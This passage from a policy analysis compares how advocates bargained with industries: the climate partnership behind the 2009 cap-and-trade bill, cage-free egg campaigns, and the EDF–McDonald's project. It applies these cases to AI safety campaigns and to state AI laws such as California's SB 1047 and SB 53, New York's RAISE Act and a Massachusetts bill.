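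Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey based their climate bill on the blueprint. To win support, they gave most of the allowances away. Their *Proposed Allowance Allocation* (2009) offered the electricity sector 35% of them, enough to cover 90% of its emissions at the time. Oil refiners complained that they would get only 2%. Power Magazine's *Three Firms Quit USCAP* reported that this would cover about half of the emissions from refining. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against.

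USCAP members BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell also helped fund opposition to cap and trade through their membership of the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against it that summer. In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar left USCAP. ConocoPhillips (2010) said that it still supported mandatory national limits on emissions, but that the bills in Congress were unfair to refiners and ignored the benefits of natural gas. A bargain with part of an industry is often vulnerable to opposition from the rest of it. Other livestock farmers, for example, later helped to block a federal bill on hen cages that egg producers had agreed with animal welfare groups.

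Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) describes how ConocoPhillips benefited from joining the partnership. On the day the company joined in April 2007, the investment firm Trillium withdrew a shareholder resolution that would have pressed it to invest more in clean energy. The company's chief executive had promised that more efforts were under way. Almost three years later, a reporter asked a Trillium vice president whether the company had met the firm's expectations. "No, quite the opposite," she replied. Trillium had given up its leverage in exchange for ConocoPhillips' membership and a vague promise, neither of which obliged the company to spend anything.

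The bill never reached a final vote in the Senate. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, dropped it because no version could get 60 votes.

### Skocpol and her critics

The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, argued that USCAP relied on bargaining among insiders after politics had changed. Its members assumed that Republicans would follow big business. But by 2009 Republican politicians were more afraid of conservative activists than of business. These activists included the new Tea Party movement, whose members shouted at Democrats in public meetings that summer.

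She also thought that the partnership constrained companies less than environmental groups. A company could negotiate for the most favourable bill possible while belonging to a trade association that was trying to defeat it, but an environmental group that publicly demanded more would have broken the agreement. EDF's president, Fred Krupp, had built his career on working with business, so he could hardly leave. The groups therefore kept making concessions on free allowances and other terms.

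Skocpol compared their campaign with the one for President Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over two years, much of it on linking unions and community groups across the country. It named private insurers as the enemy and demanded a public insurance plan that would compete with them. When that demand failed, the coalition dropped it and kept pressing Congress to pass the rest. Climate campaigners spent more, but much of it went on television advertisements with vague slogans about jobs. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

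Eric Pooley, a journalist who had written a book on the climate campaign before joining EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was the most effective part of the campaign. He argued that the partnership had broken business's veto over climate legislation and was the biggest reason the bill passed the House. He said its members had always known they also needed public support and had tried to build it, but too few allies joined them and they had too little time. He put more of the blame for the bill's failure on Obama's decision to put health care first and on the oil industry's spending.

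Joe Romm, a climate blogger, blamed opponents and the media for most of the failure, and among the bill's supporters he blamed Obama most. Writing in Grist, he argued that the biggest avoidable mistake was not using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some bills with 51 votes. Romm's own evidence also supports Skocpol. In March 2009, Reid told Krupp, an environmental leader, and Jim Rogers, Duke Energy's chief executive, that he might try reconciliation, and they talked him out of it. According to Pooley's book, Rogers wanted to keep the 60-vote requirement as insurance that the bill would suit him, so Krupp had helped a company protect its veto over the bill.

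Reid may not have been able to use the 51-vote procedure anyway. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule it out for climate legislation.

The recession's effect is harder to assess. Cap and trade would have raised energy bills when many people were losing their jobs, and Time argued that there was no path to 60 votes in 2009 whatever campaigners did. Skocpol answered that health reform passed in the same recession, but health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades and passed without Republican votes. The climate bill needed some Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states would not support it. One former Republican senator told Time that if Obama was for something, "we had to be against it". More local organising might have won over a few Democrats, but it is hard to see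 how it would have won over many Republicans.

David Roberts, who covered the bill as a journalist, agreed with most of Skocpol's account but warned against hindsight. In his Grist article *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, he wrote that without the recession or the filibuster, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's strategy. This is a good reason not to treat the Senate's failure as proof that negotiating with companies was wrong. Skocpol's point about unequal commitments is stronger, because the environmental groups would have been in a weak position even if the bill had passed. When it failed, they were left with what Gamson called acceptance without new advantages.

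Funders who accept Skocpol's argument can still apply it badly. Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing* later accused climate campaigners of "mass movement cosplay", meaning they made demands as if they had a large public following.

### How far AI resembles tobacco and climate

The people who negotiated for the public in these cases did not control the main threat to the companies. State attorneys general and the FDA could hurt the tobacco companies, while Myers could offer little except his approval. The environmental groups in USCAP had even less leverage once the Senate stalled. AI safety advocates are in a similar position. State attorneys general can sue an AI company for harm it has already done to users, and the company may pay to settle. But nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, so lawsuits help advocates of a pause much less than they helped opponents of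 smoking.

State legislatures are a more useful comparison. AI developers dislike following different rules in different states, and OpenAI has pushed for federal preemption. Advocates could offer to accept preemption in exchange for a strong national law, but they would risk repeating the mistake of 1965, when health groups accepted a weak national rule that prevented states from passing better ones. To reduce that risk, they could insist that the national law override state laws only on subjects it regulates, or only for a few years.

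Nobody could speak for either movement as a whole. The other negotiators picked Myers, and many health advocates learned about his role too late to influence it. USCAP's environmental groups represented only part of their movement, and Pooley complained that groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill didn't inspire them. The AI safety movement is at least as divided, and a developer that wants a partner can choose the group that asks for the least. A negotiator could reduce that risk by publishing minimum terms before talks begin and reporting back to other groups during them, which Myers failed to do.

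Each industry's fears also affected how much it would concede. The tobacco companies feared that lawsuits would bankrupt them, and they were willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the 1997 deal, which would have let them keep selling cigarettes to adults. The companies in USCAP had less to fear and disagreed about who should bear the cost, so the refiners left when utilities got better terms. AI developers also have conflicting interests, since a rule that suits Anthropic may hurt a company that publishes its model weights. Most of them could accept a law on testing and transparency, as the tobacco companies could accept advertising limits. A pause would be more like a ban on cigarettes, which neither the 1997 deal nor the 2009 Act included.

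The tobacco deal would have been much easier to enforce than the promises USCAP's members made to one another. The companies would have signed binding contracts, and the penalty for missing the youth smoking targets would have been automatic. An established national survey measured how many teenagers smoked. USCAP's companies, by contrast, could lobby against their own blueprint and leave when they liked. The AI developers' June 2026 statements about slowing down were closer to the USCAP arrangement, because they imposed no penalty on a company that changed its mind. A law could add penalties, but regulators would also need a measure of dangerous AI development as hard to dispute as a count of teenage smokers.

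## Campaigns aimed at single companies

The tobacco and climate deals both needed 60 votes in the Senate and never got them. A campaign against one company needs only that company to agree, and if the demand is narrow enough, anyone can check whether the company has kept its promise. Animal welfare groups have run campaigns like this for about two decades, mostly to get hens out of cages.

### From a private request to a public ranking

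The Congressional Research Service's *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare* estimates that hens in conventional cages laid about 95% of American eggs in 2011. A cage generally held six to ten birds, and each bird had on average 67 square inches of floor, less than a sheet of letter paper. In a cage-free barn, hens can walk on the floor and use nesting boxes, though they stay indoors. The Humane Society of the United States, the country's largest animal protection group, began a campaign in 2005 to persuade food companies to switch to cage-free eggs.

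A typical campaign starts with a private request, and some end there. One researcher recalls that the British branch of The Humane League won about 50 commitments in its first year with a single employee, mostly by asking for something nobody had asked for before.

Campaigners ask a company to make the change by a set date. Burger King began working with the Humane Society in 2007 to phase out caged eggs, and in April 2012 it promised to finish by 2017. Companies need the time because farmers have to convert their barns, but a distant deadline also lets an executive make a promise that a successor will have to keep.

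If the company refuses, campaigners turn to petitions, protests and hostile publicity. Different groups often handle the friendly and hostile stages. Compassion in World Farming works closely with the industry, while The Humane League is willing to embarrass it. When both want the same pledge, a company can meet The Humane League's demand by signing with Compassion in World Farming. An AI developer can't meet Stop AI's demands by agreeing to METR's, because the two groups' demands have almost nothing in common.

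Campaigners try to choose a demand that costs the company less than the campaign would. *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask* suggests that a company should be willing to pay up to the damage the campaign might do. The post warns that precise estimates are unreliable, so campaigners should also study the company's suppliers and what motivates its decision-makers.

Once the company agrees, the group thanks it publicly, as Mercy For Animals did with Popeyes, and then keeps checking that it follows through. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups in 72 countries, publishes a yearly ranking that sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs", according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025).

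Campaigners thank a company again when it finishes the switch. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in places such as airports and railway stations, for reaching 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, however, 62% of the supply was physically cage-free, and the company also counted credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere. The alliance praised it for publishing the breakdown. Still, buying credits doesn't remove the cages from a company's own supply chain, and Jaffee's history of fair-trade coffee is a reason to watch how widely credits come to be accepted.

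### How many companies kept their word

By May 2024, food companies had made nearly 2,600 cage-free commitments and 1,199 companies had completed the switch. The Open Wing Alliance published these counts, which are its own, in a press release that The Baja Post printed as *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024). Companies had fulfilled 89% of the commitments due in 2023 or earlier, and most of the other unfulfilled commitments were not yet due. A year later, the rate had risen to 92% for commitments due in 2024 or earlier, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*.

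The rate probably overstates how much has changed for hens. It counts companies rather than birds, so a small café chain weighs as much as a supermarket. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* asked the alliance to report the share of hens or eggs instead. The rate also leaves out promises due in 2025, when several major American companies were supposed to finish. 112.ua's *Why US Supermarkets Are Delaying the Cage-Free Egg Revolution*, a summary of reporting by Vox, attributes most of the delay to grocers, including Food Lion's owner, Ahold Delhaize. Grocers control over half of the egg market.

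Campaigners responded by publishing the names of companies that had missed their own deadlines. The Humane League's *2026 Eggsposé* (2026) argues that egg prices have stabilised and producers are ready, so these companies are "out of excuses". The grocers missed their deadlines even though campaigners were watching them closely, so tracking doesn't guarantee compliance. It is harder to know whether companies keep pledges that nobody tracks, because finding out requires checking.

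About 48% of American laying hens were cage-free in May 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*, an industry source. In 2011, about 5% of eggs came from cage-free or free-range hens. Campaigners can't be credited with all of that increase. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that a surge in pledges doesn't prove that outreach to companies caused it, and notes that ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Caputo, Lusk and Tonsor (2023), whose research had support from egg producers and the food industry, attributed the shift to state rules, retailers' pledges and consumer demand.

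These causes are hard to separate because each can strengthen the others. A retailer that has promised to sell only cage-free eggs has less reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same. A farmer who expects such laws will see less risk in building a cage-free barn.

Animal advocates disagree about how much the hens gained. Johnston estimated that their hours of suffering fell by nearly half. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) finds minimal improvements at most, and in some cases worse problems than in cages. PETA opposes all egg farming, so it has a reason to stress the failures, but its claim that the marketing gives shoppers a false picture of "happy" hens doesn't depend on that opposition. AI campaigners could face the same argument over a safety policy, even if a company publishes it exactly as they asked.

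### The 2011 egg agreement

The Humane Society also used ballot initiatives while it pressed companies. In 2008, Californians voted to ban conventional cages starting in 2015. Michigan passed a law in 2009 to phase them out, and in 2010 Ohio agreed to stop construction of new ones in return for an end to a ballot campaign.

These campaigns worried United Egg Producers, whose members keep at least 90% of the country's laying hens. Its president, Gene Gregory, said the industry could not win such votes even if it raised millions of dollars. WATTAgNet's *Egg producers hear case for laying hen welfare agreement* reports that his organisation then got a tip that Wayne Pacelle, the Humane Society's president, might discuss "enriched" cages, which have perches, nesting boxes and more room.

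In July 2011 the two organisations announced that they would jointly seek a federal law. It would have required all egg farmers to move to enriched cages over 15 to 16 years, roughly doubling the space for each hen. It would also have required cartons to show how the hens lived, and banned farmers from withholding food or water to make hens moult and start a new laying cycle.

In return, the Humane Society immediately suspended its ballot initiatives in Oregon and Washington. It promised not to support other initiatives, sue or investigate the egg producers, or fund anyone else who would undermine the deal. United Poultry Concerns' *Agreement Raises Hopes & Fears* quotes a newspaper report of one exception, for "especially egregious practices".

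#### Why Congress never passed it

Cattle and pork producers and the American Farm Bureau Federation lobbied against the bill. It covered only hens, and a later version explicitly exempted other livestock, but they feared that Congress would regulate their farms next. The egg producers were also divided. Their executive committee did not vote unanimously for the deal, and the general membership never voted on it.

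Several animal groups opposed it too, including PETA, Friends of Animals and the Humane Farming Association. They objected that an enriched cage is still a cage, and that the law could override state bans and stop voters from passing new ones.

The bill had 153 co-sponsors in the House in 2012 and the backing of the American Veterinary Medical Association, but neither chamber voted on it. Supporters tried to attach it to the farm bill, a large package that Congress passes every few years. Senator Mike Johanns warned that this would "bring the farm bill down". In February 2014, after the farm bill had passed without it, the egg producers ended the partnership. Pacelle blamed a dysfunctional Congress and "bullying and lobbying by other sectors of animal agriculture", as Agri-Pulse's *Egg producers, Humane Society end joint effort on egg bill* (2014) reported.

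The Humane Farming Association's *Industry Drops Egg Bill* (2014) offers a harsher explanation, alleging that the producers never expected the bill to pass and mainly wanted the Humane Society on record as accepting cages. The producers did lobby for more than two years, which is some evidence against this. But whatever their motives, the terms favoured them. They got relief from ballot campaigns as soon as they signed, while the hens would get nothing until Congress acted. A group that bargains for a law its partner can't enact should set a date for its own truce to expire.

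After 2014, advocates concentrated on the companies that buy eggs. Between 2015 and 2018 they won cage-free pledges from almost all the largest retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies in America and Europe. State laws also spread, although the Humane Farming Association had predicted that the Humane Society would not revive its ballot measures against cages.

The bill's failure was good for the half of the flock that is now cage-free, because the pledges asked for more than enriched cages. Many of the other hens would have had much more room by the end of 2029 under the bill. They now depend on state laws and on companies that are already late on their pledges.

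### McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund

The Environmental Defense Fund, which later helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, took a friendlier approach with McDonald's. In 1990 the company was selling burgers in polystyrene foam boxes known as clamshells. The two organisations set up a seven-person task force to reduce McDonald's waste.

Two of its members later described the ground rules in an account by Kellogg for the University of Michigan. The environmental group took no money from McDonald's, the company did not have to follow its advice, and the two sides "agreed to disagree". In a court transcript published by McSpotlight (1994), a company witness confirmed that each side had paid its own expenses.

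The Environmental Defense Fund developed these rules into a model agreement for later partnerships. *Catalyzing Environmental Results* (Fastiggi 1999) explains that the group could withdraw at any time, publish a dissent in the joint final report, and continue to campaign during the project. The agreements restricted the company's use of the group's name in marketing and protected confidential business data, but did not treat everything the company handed over as secret. A group that inspects AI systems could ask for nearly the same terms.

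Through its access to the company, the task force learned something protesters could not have seen, which was that nearly 80% of the waste came from behind the counter, in food preparation and supply, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste*. The company's experts worked with the group on 42 steps. By 1999, these had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging and cut restaurant waste by 30%, according to a joint announcement by the Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's. The changes saved an estimated $6 million a year, far less than the "billions" in the Environmental Defense Fund's title. All these figures come from the two partners, who both had reason to present the project as a success.

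#### The children who protested first

McDonald's had a strong reason to look for a partner. From 1987, the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste had coordinated McToxics, a national campaign against foam packaging. Children did much of the protesting outside local restaurants, whose managers could not change the packaging because of their franchise agreements. Several cities, including Berkeley and Minneapolis, had also banned foam food packaging. The Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* suggests that the threat of more laws may have helped persuade the company.

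McDonald's announced in November 1990 that it would stop using the clamshell. The task force had been working for only three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald’s to Do Away With Foam Packages*. In *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure from Kids*, Montague (1990) complained that newspapers had credited the wrong people and that McDonald's had called in the Environmental Defense Fund "only at the bitter end when the jig was up". The Clearinghouse's successor, CHEJ, recalls that the children were angry at being left out.

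The protesters probably deserve most of the credit for McDonald's dropping the clamshell. But the company did not want to look as if it was "caving in", and working with scientists gave it a more comfortable way to change course. The Environmental Defense Fund has a stronger claim to credit for the reductions behind the counter, which the protesters had not asked for.

Neither approach got McDonald's to stop using foam entirely. The company kept using foam cups for hot drinks in the United States until 2012. It set a deadline of the end of 2018 for eliminating foam packaging worldwide, after a shareholder proposal to phase it out received 32% of the votes cast.

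### Would this work on an AI company?

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended corporate campaigns to people in AI safety. In the writer's view, the field had plenty of expert research and a few volunteer protesters, but no full-time staff applying steady pressure to particular companies. The writer proposed borrowing campaigners from animal charities, which have expertise but need money.

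A campaigner who had just left The Humane League to explore this idea replied that the costs could be much higher for AI companies. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays perhaps 10% to 30% more for one ingredient and can start within weeks or months, while an AI company that slows down might lose its whole market. The campaigner pointed out that Google treated Microsoft's addition of a chatbot to Bing as an emergency, even though Google had more than 90% of web searches.

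The forum writer answered that this fear also gives campaigners leverage, because a developer afraid of losing a few months should take any threat of delay seriously. The campaigner was persuaded, but the argument works only for demands that don't themselves cause delay, because competition makes developers less willing to agree to a slowdown as well as more vulnerable to disruption. A small nonprofit also can't easily delay a training run by lawful means.

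Developers also resemble the egg producers more than they resemble Burger King. Burger King can sell burgers whatever cages its suppliers use, but the producers had invested in those cages. They negotiated only after losing a costly state vote, and even then they asked for 15 years or more to change.

This suggests aiming some AI campaigns at customers. A bank that uses a developer's model could demand outside safety tests before it renews a contract, and moving to another supplier might cost it relatively little. The comparison with cage-free egg campaigns doesn't hold for a pause, though, because food companies could buy from existing cage-free farms, while a customer that wants the most capable models can't get them from a frontier developer that has stopped developing them.

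Cooperative projects have a similar limit. Fastiggi advises environmental groups to show how each change will cut costs, reduce risk or raise revenue, because appeals to altruism are "sometimes effective, but not always". AI safety advocates can make that kind of business case for tests that catch a dangerous fault before customers find it, but a halt to training more powerful models is much harder to justify that way.

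#### Asking for something checkable

A campaigner also needs to know what to ask for. The former Humane League campaigner noted that food companies will readily promise to be "committed to animal welfare" but resist promising to meet a named standard, which could expose them to legal liability. Early AI safety commitments were more like the vague kind, partly because nobody had agreed which tests a company should run.

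Animal groups solved a similar problem when campaigning for slower-growing chickens. They did not yet know which breeds were best, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier approved after research at the University of Guelph. An AI company could likewise promise to run tests that a trusted outside body would choose later, and to publish the results. Unlike the American fair-trade certifier, that body would have to be financially independent of the companies.

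#### The Midas Project

Johnston founded The Midas Project, a watchdog group for technology companies, to try this kind of campaign on AI. In its June 2024 launch announcement, the group named Cognition, a fast-growing start-up developing autonomous coding agents, as its first major target. Cognition had told the public almost nothing about how it would test for misuse or other harm. The Midas Project asked it to publish the kind of safety policy, based on risk evaluations, that had become standard in the industry.

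The demand was well chosen because Cognition could meet it without other companies acting, rivals had already published such policies, and anyone could see whether one appeared. But the campaign had little leverage over Cognition, a start-up with few consumer customers to lose. Someone who questioned the group about its plans observed that animal campaigns seem to have influenced only companies that sell to consumers, whereas a coding agent looks like a product for other businesses. It is unclear what the campaign achieved.

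The Midas Project has also copied the tracking stage. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments to adopt policies with "red lines" for dangerous models. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that companies had fallen short of these promises. It warned against letting them gain "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through.

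The egg pledges differ partly in cost and time, since food companies had years to make a modest change. They are also easier to measure. A retailer can count its cage-free eggs, but someone assessing a red line has to judge whether the danger is defined clearly enough and whether the company would really stop on reaching it. Campaigners could make that judgment easier by asking each company to name the test, the score that would trigger action and the person outside the company who would see the result.

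## Bargaining over state AI safety laws, 2024 to 2026

Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made in Seoul, but a law can impose one. Because there was no federal standard, much of the bargaining over AI safety law took place in state capitals. In a partial reversal of the usual roles, developers there offered conditional approval, and legislators changed their bills to win it.

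### SB 1047 and Anthropic's offer

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. By July 2024 the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test their models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and be able to shut the models down. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The state could have sued a developer for large penalties before anyone was harmed. Wiener had already narrowed the bill to cover fewer models, and Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that lobbyists had bullied him into it.

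On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a letter headed "support if amended". Its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so regulators might well enforce the wrong ones. He wanted every large developer to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but to decide for itself what the plan contained. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the developer shared liability. Dempsey reasoned that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

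He also asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury, the whistleblower protections for contractors, and a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. He wanted companies to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener made all of its changes, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if he made only some.

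Wiener made some of the changes Anthropic had suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that the version approved in committee on 15 August had no perjury penalty or Frontier Model Division. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, but could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. Wiener said he believed he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns.

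Six days later, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He said companies like his could manage the burden, but he still worried about the audit rules, the short reporting deadline and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

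Wiener made about half the changes Anthropic had requested and received a partial endorsement. Anthropic kept to its terms, since it had promised nothing for partial acceptance. Wiener might have done better to ask, before amending the bill, which changes would be enough for the company's full support.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that frontier AI affects national security, that the federal government should regulate it, and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. If the company objected to every state law of this kind, no amendment would have gained its support.

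The amendments did not persuade many other opponents either. Bargaining with Anthropic had addressed its objections, but most other critics had different ones. On the day the committee approved the amendments, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the changes appeased a couple of leading companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

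The bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. Anthropic could not have helped to answer the first objection, because it had asked for a way to narrow the range of covered models further.

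### SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025 and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. It would make companies publish and follow their safety plans but would not make them liable for harm their models caused. Wiener ended one of his social media messages announcing the amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

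Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained that the bill at first required independent audits to check whether large developers were keeping their safety promises. The audits would have started in 2030, but legislators removed them in the last weeks of the session. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists these among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

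Another late edit narrowed when companies had to report theft of, or tampering with, model weights. In July, the bill required a report whenever the incident could create a safety risk. After 5 September, it required one only if someone was injured or killed. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train its safeguards away. If companies report a theft only after someone is hurt, the report comes too late to prevent that.

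It is unclear who asked for each cut, and Wiener's staff told the newspaper they could not say. His communications director said the discussions had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final cuts to the bill and before the legislature passed it. The company praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It also suggested improvements, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered.

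The table compares what Anthropic requested in 2024 with the two bills in their final form.

| | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published, with contents up to the company | Required, with details up to the company | Published, with standards up to the company |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | No new liability |
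| New oversight body | None | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Outside audits | Not mentioned | Required | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | Shorter than Anthropic wanted | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | No | Yes | No |

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had wanted, but it was weaker than Anthropic's own proposal in an important way, because it punishes companies for breaking their plans but not for writing weak ones. In August 2024 Amodei had written that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and he considered stronger incentives essential. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, so it was probably not the only one pressing for a lighter law.

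LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. Google took no public position. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even one that had only raised the risk of serious harm. The bill would have let state officials read most of the passages that companies removed from their published safety plans, and it would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders.

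New York governors can ask for changes to a bill after it passes. In October, MultiState (2025) suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, which would help answer complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws. She signed the bill in December, after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for repeat offenders to $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

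Concessions in one state can therefore weaken a bill in another. Once California had settled for a $1 million fine, companies could argue that New York's much larger fines were out of step with California's. But SB 53 may also have made it easier for Hochul to sign a bill at all, as MultiState had predicted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) points out that how California implements its law will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

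Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that requires a yearly third-party audit, a provision California had given up. The audit mainly checks whether developers are following their own safety guidelines and making the required disclosures. Otherwise the three laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

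OpenAI now wants other states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Two years earlier, Kwon argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. The company may have come to accept audits, or it may have decided that supporting a law it finds tolerable is the best way to prevent a stricter one. Cigarette companies gained from a similar bargain in 1965, when Congress required warning labels on packets and barred states from requiring stronger ones. Illinois can't bar other states from passing stricter laws, so OpenAI has to persuade each of them separately.

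The sponsors of the three laws did not think they had solved the problem. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate and third parties could verify. The five legislators, who included Wiener, wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

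They offered the companies nothing in return and named no penalty for refusing. They did describe their laws as the strongest enacted "so far", which a developer could read as a hint that tougher laws might follow. Under the rule for when a company concedes, that hint adds little leverage unless executives expect more such laws if they refuse than if they agree.

### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts may pass a tougher law. In July 2026 its Senate voted to require independent reviews, at least every 120 days, of the catastrophic risks from leading developers' frontier models. Outside organisations would assess whether a model could contribute to a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or did at least $1 billion in damage (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The reviewers would not have to rely on the developer's own guidelines.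 The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared.

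Fowler's comparison fairly describes the extra work, but it also shows a gap in the Illinois audit. The auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own plan, and so can approve a company whose plan is poor. The concern about delay is harder to assess. The state could not block a release over a bad review, so any delay would have to come from the review process itself.

Anthropic's support is less of a reversal than it looks. Amodei told Newsom in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies knew more about which precautions worked. Anthropic then backed more demanding rules on roughly that schedule. It may also expect the reviews to burden its competitors more than itself. Advocates don't need to determine which motive matters more, as long as the company keeps supporting the text.

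The bill's prospects are uncertain. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the Senate put the requirement into a large economic development bill. The House had passed its own version, which doesn't mention frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two since 30 July. If both chambers don't agree on a final text by 5 January 2027, the bill dies. Governor Maura Healey, who has been courting AI companies, would also have to accept the safeguards, which she left out of her original proposal.

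### Did the concessions work?

This history can be read as failed appeasement. Wiener removed a new agency and the power to sue before a disaster from his bill, and Anthropic responded with a letter of qualified support. Other companies still opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 then started as a weaker bill and lost its audit requirement as well. On this reading, a modest bill attracts nearly as much opposition as an ambitious one, so advocates should have asked for more.

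On another reading, bargaining divided the industry and made SB 53 possible. Anthropic's letters showed Wiener which parts of a safety law a leading developer could accept. By 2025 the company was publicly telling the governor, who worried about losing AI businesses, that the law was workable. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Anthropic saying it was proud to have helped "bring industry to the table".

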